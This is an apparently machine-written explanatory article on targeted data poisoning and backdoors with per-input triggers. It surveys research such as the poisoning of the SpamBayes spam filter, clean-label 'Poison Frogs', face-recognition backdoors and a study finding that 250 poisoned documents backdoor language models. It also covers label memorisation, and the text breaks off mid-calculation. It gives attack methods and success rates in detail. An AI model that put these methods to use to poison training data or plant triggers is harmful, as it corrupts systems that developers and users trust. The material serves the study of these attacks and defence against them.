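# Data poisoning aimed at a single input, and backdoor triggers that differ from input to input

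## How training data can be used to attack a classifier

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters part of the data a machine learning system learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not have to break into anything, because companies collect training images and text from the public web, and a spam filter learns from messages that strangers send. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists cases from outside the laboratory, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its conversations with users.

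Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one input chosen by the attacker, without changing its answers on other inputs. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger.

A contractor bidding for a job might want to keep the customer from reading a rival's bid. The rival's email is honest, and the customer's spam filter would normally let it through. The contractor wants the filter to block that one email but treat all other mail as before, because the customer would soon switch off a filter that lost ordinary messages. The rival's email is the *target input*, and "spam" is the *attacker's label*, the wrong answer the attacker wants for it. A fraudster might instead want the filter to let through one particular scam email, in which case the attacker's label would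 be "legitimate".

### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developer starts with a training set, in which each example consists of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and with a loss function $\ell$, which measures how far the classifier's answer is from the label. Training looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest total loss, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as

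$$f^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

In a neural network, $f$ depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training computes the gradient, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

Each training example contributes one term to the sum in the formula. Training lowers the term of a *poisoned example*, one that the attacker has added or altered, in the same way as any other. If the easiest way to fit the poisoned example also makes the classifier get the target input wrong, ordinary training produces the error the attacker wants.

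A network computes its answer in layers. The numbers that the final classification layer takes as input are called the *features* of $x$, written $\phi(x)$. With two labels, the final layer calculates $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are that layer's weights, and the network answers "spam" if the result is above zero. The points where the result is exactly zero form the *decision boundary*. Two emails with nearly identical features usually fall on the same side of it, even if they look nothing alike to a person.

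Developers who train from scratch start with random weights and fit every layer to the data they have collected. Transfer learning takes less computation because the developer starts with a network that is already trained, then either trains only a new final layer or briefly retrains the whole network. The attacker's task depends heavily on which method the developer uses. When the developer trains the whole network, the features change along with the decision boundary. When the earlier layers stay frozen, every input keeps the same features throughout training, so the attacker can compute them in advance, and a poisoned example can move only the decision boundary.

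### Moving the boundary instead of the input

Evasion, the better-known attack on classifiers, does not interfere with training. The attacker makes a small change to an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) illustrates evasion as moving an input across a fixed decision boundary, and poisoning as moving the boundary so that an unchanged input ends up on the other side.

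The contractor cannot use evasion, because the rival writes their own email, but the contractor can send mail to the customer. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same case, in which a retailer wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's messages.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried exactly this on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes is much simpler than a neural network and learns by counting. For each word $t$ it computes a raw score

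$$P_S(t) = \frac{N_H\,N_S(t)}{N_H\,N_S(t) + N_S\,N_H(t)},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(t)$ and $N_H(t)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones in a message into a single number between 0 and 1. Above 0.9 it classifies the message as spam, up to 0.15 as legitimate, and in between as "unsure". The attacker sends messages full of words that the rival's bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. The customer's system trains on those messages as spam, and the scores of the words go up.

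In a made-up example, the training set holds 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate emails, and the rival's product name occurs in 20 of the legitimate emails and one of the spam emails. The name's raw score is 1/21, or about 0.05. Training the filter on 100 attack emails that contain the name raises that score to 0.83. A common word that occurs in 1,000 legitimate emails and 500 spam emails only goes from 0.33 to 0.37, even if all 100 attack emails contain it. The attack therefore mostly affects words peculiar to the target input, and emails without those words keep roughly the same score.

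Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on an inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam. They targeted 20 randomly selected legitimate emails, one at a time. When the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target email, 100 attack emails made the filter misclassify it 32% of the time. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets.

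### Early attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack was against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In the same year, Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy that separated attacks that influence training from attacks that only probe a finished model. They placed both kinds on a scale from indiscriminate to targeted, where a targeted attack concerns one point or a small set of points.

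The attack they worked out mathematically was targeted. It is aimed at a deliberately naive anomaly detector for network traffic, which draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and accepts everything inside as normal. The attacker wants it to accept one particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere. By submitting points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing that intrusion, the attacker moves the average a little closer to it at each retraining. If the detector starts with $N$ legitimate points and its centre has to move by $D$ radii, the attacker needs at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ points. Moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1.7 times as many points as the detector began with, even though in this model every new point comes from the attacker.

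Ruining a whole classifier can take much less effort. Nelson and colleagues also ran a "dictionary attack", in which each attack email contains tens of thousands of words. When the words came from Usenet discussion groups, about 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A user would then disable the filter, letting spam through.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) also tried to lower overall accuracy. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave a wide margin between two classes. They trained theirs on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The attack copies an image from one class, say a 7, and gives it the other class's label. It then follows a gradient to change the image's pixels in ways that raise the loss on a separate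 set of images, whereas ordinary training follows a gradient to change the weights and lower the loss. To find this gradient, Biggio and colleagues calculated how the retrained classifier would respond to each small change in the pixels. The changes made the mislabelled 7 look rather like a 1. In the runs they present, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

An attacker who chooses a training example for its effect on the trained model faces one optimisation problem nested inside another, because training the model is itself an optimisation. Cinà and colleagues use this "bilevel" form as a common framework for poisoning attacks.

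A developer will probably notice an attack on overall accuracy, since standard performance metrics usually reveal such attacks, according to NIST. When Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a network that classified photographs as dogs or fish, to make it misclassify one chosen photograph, its accuracy on other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2%. Attacks on a chosen input already existed, including those on the spam filter and the anomaly detector. Koh and Liang had also attacked the same neural network on the same dog-and-fish task in 2017, using correctly labelled images, with a success rate of 57%. Shafahi and colleagues raised that rate to 100% and also attacked networks in which every layer is retrained.

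### What the attacker controls

An attacker who controls training data can insert new examples or modify existing ones. Anyone who can put an image on a website that a data-collecting program visits can insert an example, but modifying existing ones requires access to the dataset. An attacker who inserts examples may control only part of each one. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker chose the body of each email but had little or no control over the header.

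A *clean-label* poisoned example carries the label that a human would give it, and a *dirty-label* one carries a wrong label. (Some papers, such as *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), call the latter "poison-label".) Often the attacker can't choose the label. Suciu and colleagues describe a malware author who can submit a file to the makers of a malware detector, whose engineers then label it. The contractor's emails are also clean-label, since they are spam and the customer's system files them as spam.

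Targeted poisoning is almost trivial for an attacker who controls the labels. Shafahi and colleagues note that such an attacker can add the target input to the training set with the label they want and let the network fit it. This is why most research on targeted poisoning assumes clean labels, but the attacks do not always meet this assumption. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, recreated several published attacks and found that one "clean-label" method had turned a picture of a cat into something unrecognisable.

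Targeted poisoning requires no control over anything at test time. The rival sends the bid unaltered, because the poisoned training data has already changed how the filter will classify it. A backdoor does require control at test time, because someone has to put the trigger on the input.

### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model, the training data and the training procedure. Few real attackers do, but a defence that works in this setting should also work when the attacker knows less. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. Suciu and colleagues devised their FAIL model for the cases in between. The letters stand for the features the attacker knows about, the learning algorithm, the instances (training examples) available to the attacker, and the leverage (which features the attacker can change).

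An attacker who lacks the victim's model usually trains a stand-in, called a surrogate, on whatever similar data is available. The attacker designs the poisoned examples against the surrogate, but they may not work on the real model. In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker could poison 25 of the 2,500 images used for transfer learning (1%). The strongest attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 85% of runs when the victim used the exact network the attacker had, and in 8.5% when the victim used networks of other designs.

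Knowing the target input matters about as much. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right before showing it to the poisoned model, the attack's success rate fell from a baseline of 92% to 7%. This weakens the case that targeted poisoning threatens street cameras, which never capture the same car in exactly the same image twice. An email is an easier target, particularly if it is a bid and bids follow a common template, as Nelson and colleagues suggest.

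### Measuring an attack

The *attack success rate* has two meanings. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of attack runs in which the target input gets the attacker's label. Each run either succeeds or fails, so measuring the rate requires many runs, each with a newly trained model. Shafahi and colleagues did 1,099 runs on the dog and fish photographs, and every run succeeded. Each run used a different target input and one poisoned image among about 1,800 clean ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that other experiments, some by Shafahi and colleagues, used only 30 or 50 runs. With 30 runs and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points.

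For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, and it can be measured on one poisoned model. Lukas and Kerschbaum subtract the inputs that already belonged to the attacker's class, which would otherwise add ten percentage points if there were ten equally common classes. A 60% success rate therefore means different things for targeted poisoning and backdoors. A targeted attacker gets one outcome from each trained model and fails four times in ten, whereas an attacker with a 60% backdoor can try again on the same model with another input.

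The *poisoning fraction* is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. An attacker who alters 50 images in a training set of 50,000 has a poisoning fraction of 0.1%. A fraction of 0.1% is also one image in a training set of 1,000, or a million images in a training set of a billion. One person could make 50 poisoned images in an afternoon, but not realistically a million.

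Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their fraction of the training set predicts an attack's success on its own. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the fraction at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend across attacks, and two of the attacks swapped rank. In the 2006 anomaly detector, the number of points the attacker needs grows in proportion to the legitimate data, so the fraction is the natural measure. Large language models behave differently, at least for backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training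 text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the percentages alone would wrongly suggest that the largest model was about twenty times easier to poison.

The apparent size of an attack also depends on whether one counts messages or words. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, 204 attack emails were 2% of the messages but contained over six times as many words as all the original emails combined. Reporting the number of attack emails lets readers check a stated percentage. Nelson and colleagues describe their 300 attack emails as 16% of the original training emails, but there were 5,000 of those, so the correct figure is 6%.

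## One chosen input, or every input with a trigger

An attack on a classifier's training data has to change some predictions and leave the rest alone, unless the attacker just wants to ruin the classifier. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes each kind of attack by the inputs it should damage and the inputs it should spare. Targeted poisoning should damage the chosen inputs and spare all others, while a backdoor should damage any input that carries the trigger and spare the same input without it.

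### Targeted poisoning as a two-level problem

Let $x_t$ be the target input, $y_p$ the attacker's label, $D_p$ the set of poisoned examples and $D_c$ the clean examples that the developer also trains on. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the attacker's problem on two levels, in essence as

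$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_t),\,y_p\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

The part before "subject to" is the attacker's search for poisoned examples that make the trained network give $x_t$ the label $y_p$, and the part after it is ordinary training. Checking one candidate set exactly would require training a whole network on it, so practical attacks replace the training step with an approximation that takes less computation, for example by assuming that the features stay fixed.

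The attack succeeds if $f_{\theta^*}(x_t)=y_p$. Xu and colleagues point out that this is a stricter test than misclassification. If the attacker wants the network to classify a picture of a frog as "ship" and it outputs "deer", the attack has failed.

The formula contains no term for any other input, so an attacker could satisfy it with a network that labels everything "ship". Xu and colleagues therefore state separately, in words, that all other predictions should stay the same. Researchers usually check this by comparing test accuracy with and without the poisoned examples in the training data. This check is coarse because, on a test set of 10,000 images, an attack that spoiled twenty other predictions would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

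### A backdoor as a rule

Let $T$ be the function that adds the trigger to an input. A network $f$ has a backdoor if

$$f(T(x)) = y_p \ \text{ for almost every input } x,$$

while it classifies inputs without the trigger about as accurately as a clean network does. "Almost every input" includes inputs that neither the attacker nor the network has seen before, which is why a backdoor counts as a rule and can't be a list of stored answers.

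The same attack can target one chosen input or every input with a trigger, depending on what the poisoned examples have in common. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked a network that learns to match pictures with text from captioned web images. For targeted poisoning, they paired the target image with a different caption about the attacker's label, such as "basketball", in each poisoned example. To make a backdoor, they changed only the images, using a different one each time and adding the same small checkerboard patch to each. A network can fit many captions for one picture by learning something about that picture. When the pictures share only the patch, the easiest way to fit the captions is to connect the patch with basketball. The backdoor needed about 300 poisoned examples out of 3 million for a 50% success rate, while targeted poisoning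 needed three for 40%.

### Two meanings of "sample-specific"

Many papers call a backdoor "sample-specific" to mean that its trigger differs from sample to sample, not that it affects only one sample. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, define a backdoor as sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers. Their triggers are faint patterns that a separate network computes from each image. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) also uses the word to describe triggers, and lists it next to "source-specific", which usually means that the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes.

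The rule behind such triggers can work even on images unlike the training data. Li and colleagues poisoned 10,000 of 100,000 training photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the network then gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of triggered test images. It did the same for all 1,000 triggered photographs tested from another collection and all 1,000 triggered images of random noise.

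So attacks differ in how many inputs they cover and in whether the trigger looks the same on all of them. These two differences give four combinations, and the table adds a column for attacks without a trigger.

| | No trigger | Same pattern on every input | Different pattern on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One input** | Targeted poisoning, such as the attacks by Shafahi and colleagues on single photographs of dogs and fish | Empty: if the pattern also works on other inputs, the attack covers many inputs | Targeted poisoning in which the attacker also alters the target, and the alteration works nowhere else |
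| **Many inputs** | Subpopulation poisoning, which affects a group of similar inputs | Backdoor with a shared trigger, such as one model of sunglasses | Backdoor with per-input triggers, such as the faint patterns of Li and colleagues |

The line between the last two columns is less sharp than the definition suggests, because triggers can differ and still be interchangeable. When Li and colleagues added the trigger made for one image to another, it worked 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on a collection of celebrity faces. They suggest the rate for faces may be higher because faces have so many features in common. By their definition, the face network has a backdoor with per-input triggers, even though those triggers are almost interchangeable.

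Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, use a stricter definition, in which a trigger made for one image must also fail on every other image. They trained networks to give the correct label to images carrying another image's trigger. On three datasets, the networks classified 88% to 97% of those images correctly, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of test images that carried their own trigger. This attacker runs the whole training process, which gives them much more power than adding data to someone else's.

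"Targeted" is just as ambiguous. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special kind of targeted poisoning, and *Fragile Giants* (2024) calls them a prominent example of targeted attacks. Both contrast targeted attacks with attacks on overall accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid the problem by calling poisoning without a trigger "triggerless". They also argue that the number of inputs isn't an essential difference between triggerless and backdoor attacks, since a triggerless attack could be aimed at a collection of images.

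Data poisoning can target one chosen input or every input that carries a trigger, and what makes an attack hard differs between the two. When the target is a single input, the difficulty depends heavily on which input it is. The difficulty of a backdoor depends largely on the trigger, so Xu and colleagues left backdoors out of their study of which inputs are easiest to poison.

### One photograph against a pair of glasses

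Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried both kinds of attack on the same face recognition network. They call both backdoors because each starts from a "key", either a pattern or a single photograph, and a set of inputs made from it. When the key is a photograph, the attack is targeted poisoning with wrong labels.

The network learned to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames. The attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. For the photograph attack, Chen and colleagues picked one person's picture at random and made five copies with slight random noise, changing no colour value by more than 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. They added the copies to the training set (0.0008% of it) under another person's name. In each of ten runs, the network gave the attacker's label to the original picture and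 to all 20 new noisy copies. When they tested a different photograph, the success rate was 0%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained on clean data.

For the pattern attacks, Chen and colleagues added a pattern to pictures of many different people, gave all of those pictures the same wrong name, and tested whether the pattern would work on other faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned examples (0.01%) gave a success rate of about 90%. With a random-noise pattern, 115 examples (0.02%) gave 97% when the pattern was stronger in the test images than in the poisoned ones, but only 54% when it was equally strong in both. The attack was harder with black-framed glasses when they made the glasses faint in the training images to hide them from human reviewers. With the large size, 57 examples gave a success rate of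 7%, and it took 577 (0.1%) to get every pair of glasses they tried above 90%.

Chen and colleagues expected this gap, since a pattern has to work on many more inputs than a photograph does, but its size depends heavily on the pattern. They repeated the attacks on a second network, whose earlier layers were trained on clean faces and then frozen. Five noisy copies of a photograph still gave 100% attack success. The random pattern now needed only 11 poisoned examples for 99.9%, while a Hello Kitty cartoon needed 1,154 for 93%. A backdoor in this network took from about two to 230 times as many examples as the photograph. They report the photograph attack only with five copies, so fewer might have been enough.

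### Copies and new photographs

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers, and cropping the image or saving it in another format produces a different array, though most people would still call it the same picture. It makes sense to count such near copies as the target input, because an attacker who wants one picture misclassified will want the error to persist when a website compresses the picture.

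Whether it survives depends on the attack and the change. The noisy copies in the face experiment all got the attacker's label. Mirroring the target defeated nearly all of the attacks in the test by Schwarzschild and colleagues described earlier. Those attacks used clean-label images designed to match the target's features, whereas the face attack used mislabelled copies of the target itself. We can't conclude much about cropping or compression from either experiment, so an evaluator would have to test those separately.

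Several photographs of one person are a harder case, since the pose, lighting and background change. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with pictures of 14 cars, each photographed from all sides at steps of three to four degrees. They tried to make a network label a car as a frog by adding five poisoned images, while the network's earlier layers stayed frozen. When they designed the five images around five views of the car, the attack worked on 49.56% of the views they had not used, an improvement of over 16% on designing all five around a single view.

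If an attack works on new views of the car, the network has learned something about the car, not just particular pictures of it. An attack that works only on pictures the attacker already had is targeted poisoning with more targets. Koh and Liang's attack on 30 photographs of one dog is of this second kind, because they used all 30 to design it. Jagielski and colleagues report that it succeeded on 53% of them.

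Targets are easier to attack together if the network represents them similarly. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the experiment with other sets of 30 dog photographs, using a single poisoned image for each set. They chose the photographs at random for ten sets, and chose photographs with similar features for another ten. In the five most successful attacks of each kind, the poisoned image changed the label of 24% of the random photographs on average, and 60% of the similar ones.

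### Subpopulation poisoning

If an attack covers every picture of a certain car, or every customer in a certain age group, the attacker cannot list the inputs in advance. Jagielski and colleagues call this a subpopulation attack. The attacker picks a filter function $F$, with $F(x)=1$ for inputs in the group and $F(x)=0$ for all others. If $f_p$ is the poisoned model and $f_c$ a model trained on clean data, the *target damage* is

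$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f_p(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(f_c(x)\neq y)\ \big|\ F(x)=1\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the rise in the error rate inside the group. The *collateral damage* is the same quantity for $F(x)=0$. Both have to come from test inputs that the attacker did not use. An attacker who wants one particular label would count only the errors that produce it.

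The definition reduces to targeted poisoning if $F$ selects a single input, and to an attack on overall accuracy if $F$ selects every input. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also describes these as two extremes and argues that the attacks in between are more realistic.

To find groups, Jagielski and colleagues sorted images into 100 clusters by their features. They then took images from one cluster and added them to the training set with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they report that 126 such images in a training set of 25,000 (0.5%) produced a 74% error rate on the worst-hit cluster. Across the ten worst-hit clusters, the error rate rose by an average of 52 percentage points when they used as many poisoned images as the cluster had members. Accuracy outside the targeted cluster typically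 fell by a little over one percentage point.

The attacker in those experiments knew the design of the victim's network. When Jagielski and colleagues used a network with a different design to find the clusters, the damage fell to about 16 points. A developer could easily overlook such an attack, because a model can lose three quarters of its correct answers on a cluster that makes up 1% of the data while its overall accuracy drops by less than one point.

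Subpopulation poisoning needs no trigger, because the affected inputs occur naturally. Some authors use "trigger" more broadly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), for example, distinguishes explicit triggers, which someone adds to an input, from semantic triggers, which are features that some inputs already have. If "trigger" means only a change made at test time, an attack with a semantic trigger is subpopulation poisoning.

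Sunglasses could be either. An attacker can put them on, but a stranger who happens to own the same pair will also set off the rule. Security depends partly on whether the attacker can bring an input of their choice into the affected group. Anyone can do this with sunglasses, but if the group is green cars, the attacker needs a green car or green paint.

Jagielski and colleagues mention an earlier attack involving green cars that shows why the choice of test inputs matters. The researchers who carried it out selected certain photographs of green cars by hand and did not test the finished model on others. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the model misclassified green cars in general or only those photographs.

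### A trigger for one occasion

Suppose an attacker intends to put a sticker on one car and never use it again. If the network would also misclassify other cars with that sticker, it has a backdoor, even if the attacker uses it only once. If the sticker works only on that car, the attack is targeted poisoning. The target input is then the car with its sticker, and the attacker alters the target as well as poisoning the training data.

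Testing one triggered image per network doesn't show how reliably the trigger works within each network. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this way when they recreated a backdoor attack with 800 poisoned images. In each trial they put the trigger, a small square patch, on one target image, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. It may be that every network would have misclassified about 69% of all patched images, or that 69% of the networks had learned the rule perfectly and the others not at all. A defender inspecting one particular network would want to know which it was.

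### What to measure

To tell these attacks apart, an evaluator needs results for the target input, for near copies of it, for other members of its class, and for unrelated inputs with the trigger. From the definitions, one would expect the following:

| Test input | Targeted poisoning | Subpopulation poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target input without a trigger | Attacker's label | Wrong label, if it belongs to the group | Correct |
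| Near copies of it | Attacker's label, if the change is small enough | Wrong label | Correct |
| Other members of its class | Correct | Wrong inside the group, correct outside | Correct |
| Unrelated inputs with the trigger | Does not apply | Does not apply | Attacker's label |

For a backdoor with per-input triggers, the evaluator also has to test triggers on images they weren't made for. Otherwise the face network of Li and colleagues, where almost any trigger worked on any face, would look the same as one where only the matching trigger worked.

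Each rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a network trained on clean data. The formula for target damage already includes this comparison, because it subtracts the clean model's errors.

Chen and colleagues report results of their photograph attack for the key photograph and for near copies of it. They also tested a different photograph, which rules out the possibility that the network gives everyone the same name. They report no test on other pictures of the person in the key photograph, so it is unclear whether the network learned to misidentify the picture or the person.

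## Why a network can store one wrong answer without spreading it

In the simplest attack on a single input, the attacker adds the target itself to the training set with the attacker's label. Suppose the target is a photograph of a frog, the attacker's label is "ship", and the training set contains 5,000 other frogs with correct labels. A large neural network will usually learn to call this one frog a ship and still recognise the others. Calling every frog a ship would fit the poisoned example but produce a very high loss on the other 5,000, while calling them all frogs would leave the loss on the poisoned example high.

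Networks treat honest labelling mistakes the same way, so most of the research on this ability has nothing to do with attackers.

### Memorising a label

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without an example. Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $A$ the training procedure. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so the finished network $h$ differs from run to run. The memorisation value of example $i$ is

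$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that the network gives $x_i$ its training label, even if that label is false, when the example was in the training set. The second is the same probability when the example was not in the training set. An ordinary frog labelled "frog" might have a value of 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the network can learn to recognise it from the other frogs. A frog labelled "ship" might have a value of 1 − 0 = 1. Feldman regards a label as memorised if the value is above a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

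In the simplest attack, the first term is the attack success rate and the second is the rate at which clean networks make the same mistake. The memorisation value is therefore the part of the success rate that the attacker caused. This holds only if the attacker adds a single example. Chen and colleagues added five noisy copies of one photograph under a wrong name. If they had removed one copy, the network would probably still have learned the wrong name from the other four, so each copy would have a memorisation value near zero. Measuring memorisation in that attack would require removing all five copies together.

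Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set with a random one, so no rule connected images with labels. Inception, a standard image network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images it got 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network got 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception learned 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

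Zhang and colleagues' tests with partly random labels are more relevant to poisoning than their tests with fully random labels, because a network trained only on random labels has no correct knowledge to spoil. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and the test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore store wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones, although the wrong labels make it less accurate on other inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the random-label result to mean that even the effective model class of these networks is not simple, although they generalise well on natural data.

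Standard precautions against overfitting do not reliably stop a network from memorizing wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception still fit about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with such precautions on. But AlexNet, an older network, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels once they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Networks learn wrong labels late. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple networks on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. With 20% wrong, after five passes through the data, the network gave 96% of the mislabelled examples their true label and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation started around the tenth to twelfth pass, was half complete by about the twentieth, and reached 96% to 98% after 200 passes. The network first learned general rules,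 which classify a mislabelled frog as a frog, and then added the exceptions. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth passes and fell as the exceptions built up, though an attacker with one target would add far fewer wrong labels than these training sets contained.

Training can also suppress the exceptions without losing the rules. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test of a penalty that discourages memorisation, using ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. As the penalty grew, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. To classify ordinary images, the network seems to need little of whatever it uses to store exceptions.

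### How far a stored answer reaches

Feldman explains why memorising labels can help a network. A class such as "bird" consists of many small groups, for example one species photographed in flight, and some groups are so rare that the training set contains only one member. Memorising that member's label is useful if more of the group will turn up later, but useless if the example is a one-off. A training procedure can't distinguish these cases from one example, so it does best to memorise both.

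Feldman quantifies this for a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, in which the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit those single examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

This argument does not justify memorising "ship" as the label for a typical frog. The other 5,000 frogs already show the correct label, and Feldman points out that memorising a mistake in such a case is unnecessary and can do harm. On Feldman's account, networks do it anyway because developers have tuned their training methods on datasets with few errors, mostly on unusual examples. Memorising aggressively works best on those datasets, and an attacker can exploit this.

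The theory depends on an abstract model of data, and it is unclear how well such models apply to typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the predicted effects in real image collections. Measuring every memorisation value directly would have meant training millions of networks, so they estimated the values instead. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. They did the same with 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. The images with high values were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers, and correctly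 labelled but unusual images.

Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to measure how memorising a training image affects accuracy on test images. They define the influence of a training example on a test image as the rise in accuracy on that image when the example is in the training set. They searched for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points, and found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. When the influence was above 40 points, the two images were almost always near duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. The large majority of pairs had weaker influence, and their images usually looked very similar but came from different series. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

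Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained again. Accuracy on the test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test images they had already identified accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, with accuracy on those images falling from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed.

This is good evidence that what a network memorises stays local, but most of it concerns correct labels. Feldman and Zhang selected only pairs of images with the same label, so they did not look for test images that the network classified less accurately because it had memorised a mislabelled example. A frog labelled "ship" would probably make the network worse at classifying near duplicates of that frog, much as a correctly labelled frog makes it better.

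### One wrong label in a linear layer

A short calculation shows why the network's answers change for near copies but not for other frogs. Both this calculation and the one about triggers further down are illustrations and don't come from published experiments.

Take a final layer with two classes, in which a positive score $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$ means "frog" and a negative one means "ship". Assume that every feature vector has length 1 and that $b$ stays the same. The poisoned example $p$ is a frog with a score of +4, and training has to change that score by $c=-6$, to −2. A change $\Delta$ in the weights achieves this if $\Delta\cdot\phi(p)=c$. The smallest such change is

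$$\Delta=c\,\phi(p),$$

because any other solution has an additional part at right angles to $\phi(p)$, which makes the change larger without affecting the score of $p$.

We can reasonably assume the smallest change, because the gradient of the loss on $p$ is a multiple of $\phi(p)$, so each training step on this example moves the weights along $\phi(p)$. Zhang and colleagues also point out that, in linear models, the usual training method always reaches a solution with small weights.

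The score of any other input $x$ then changes by

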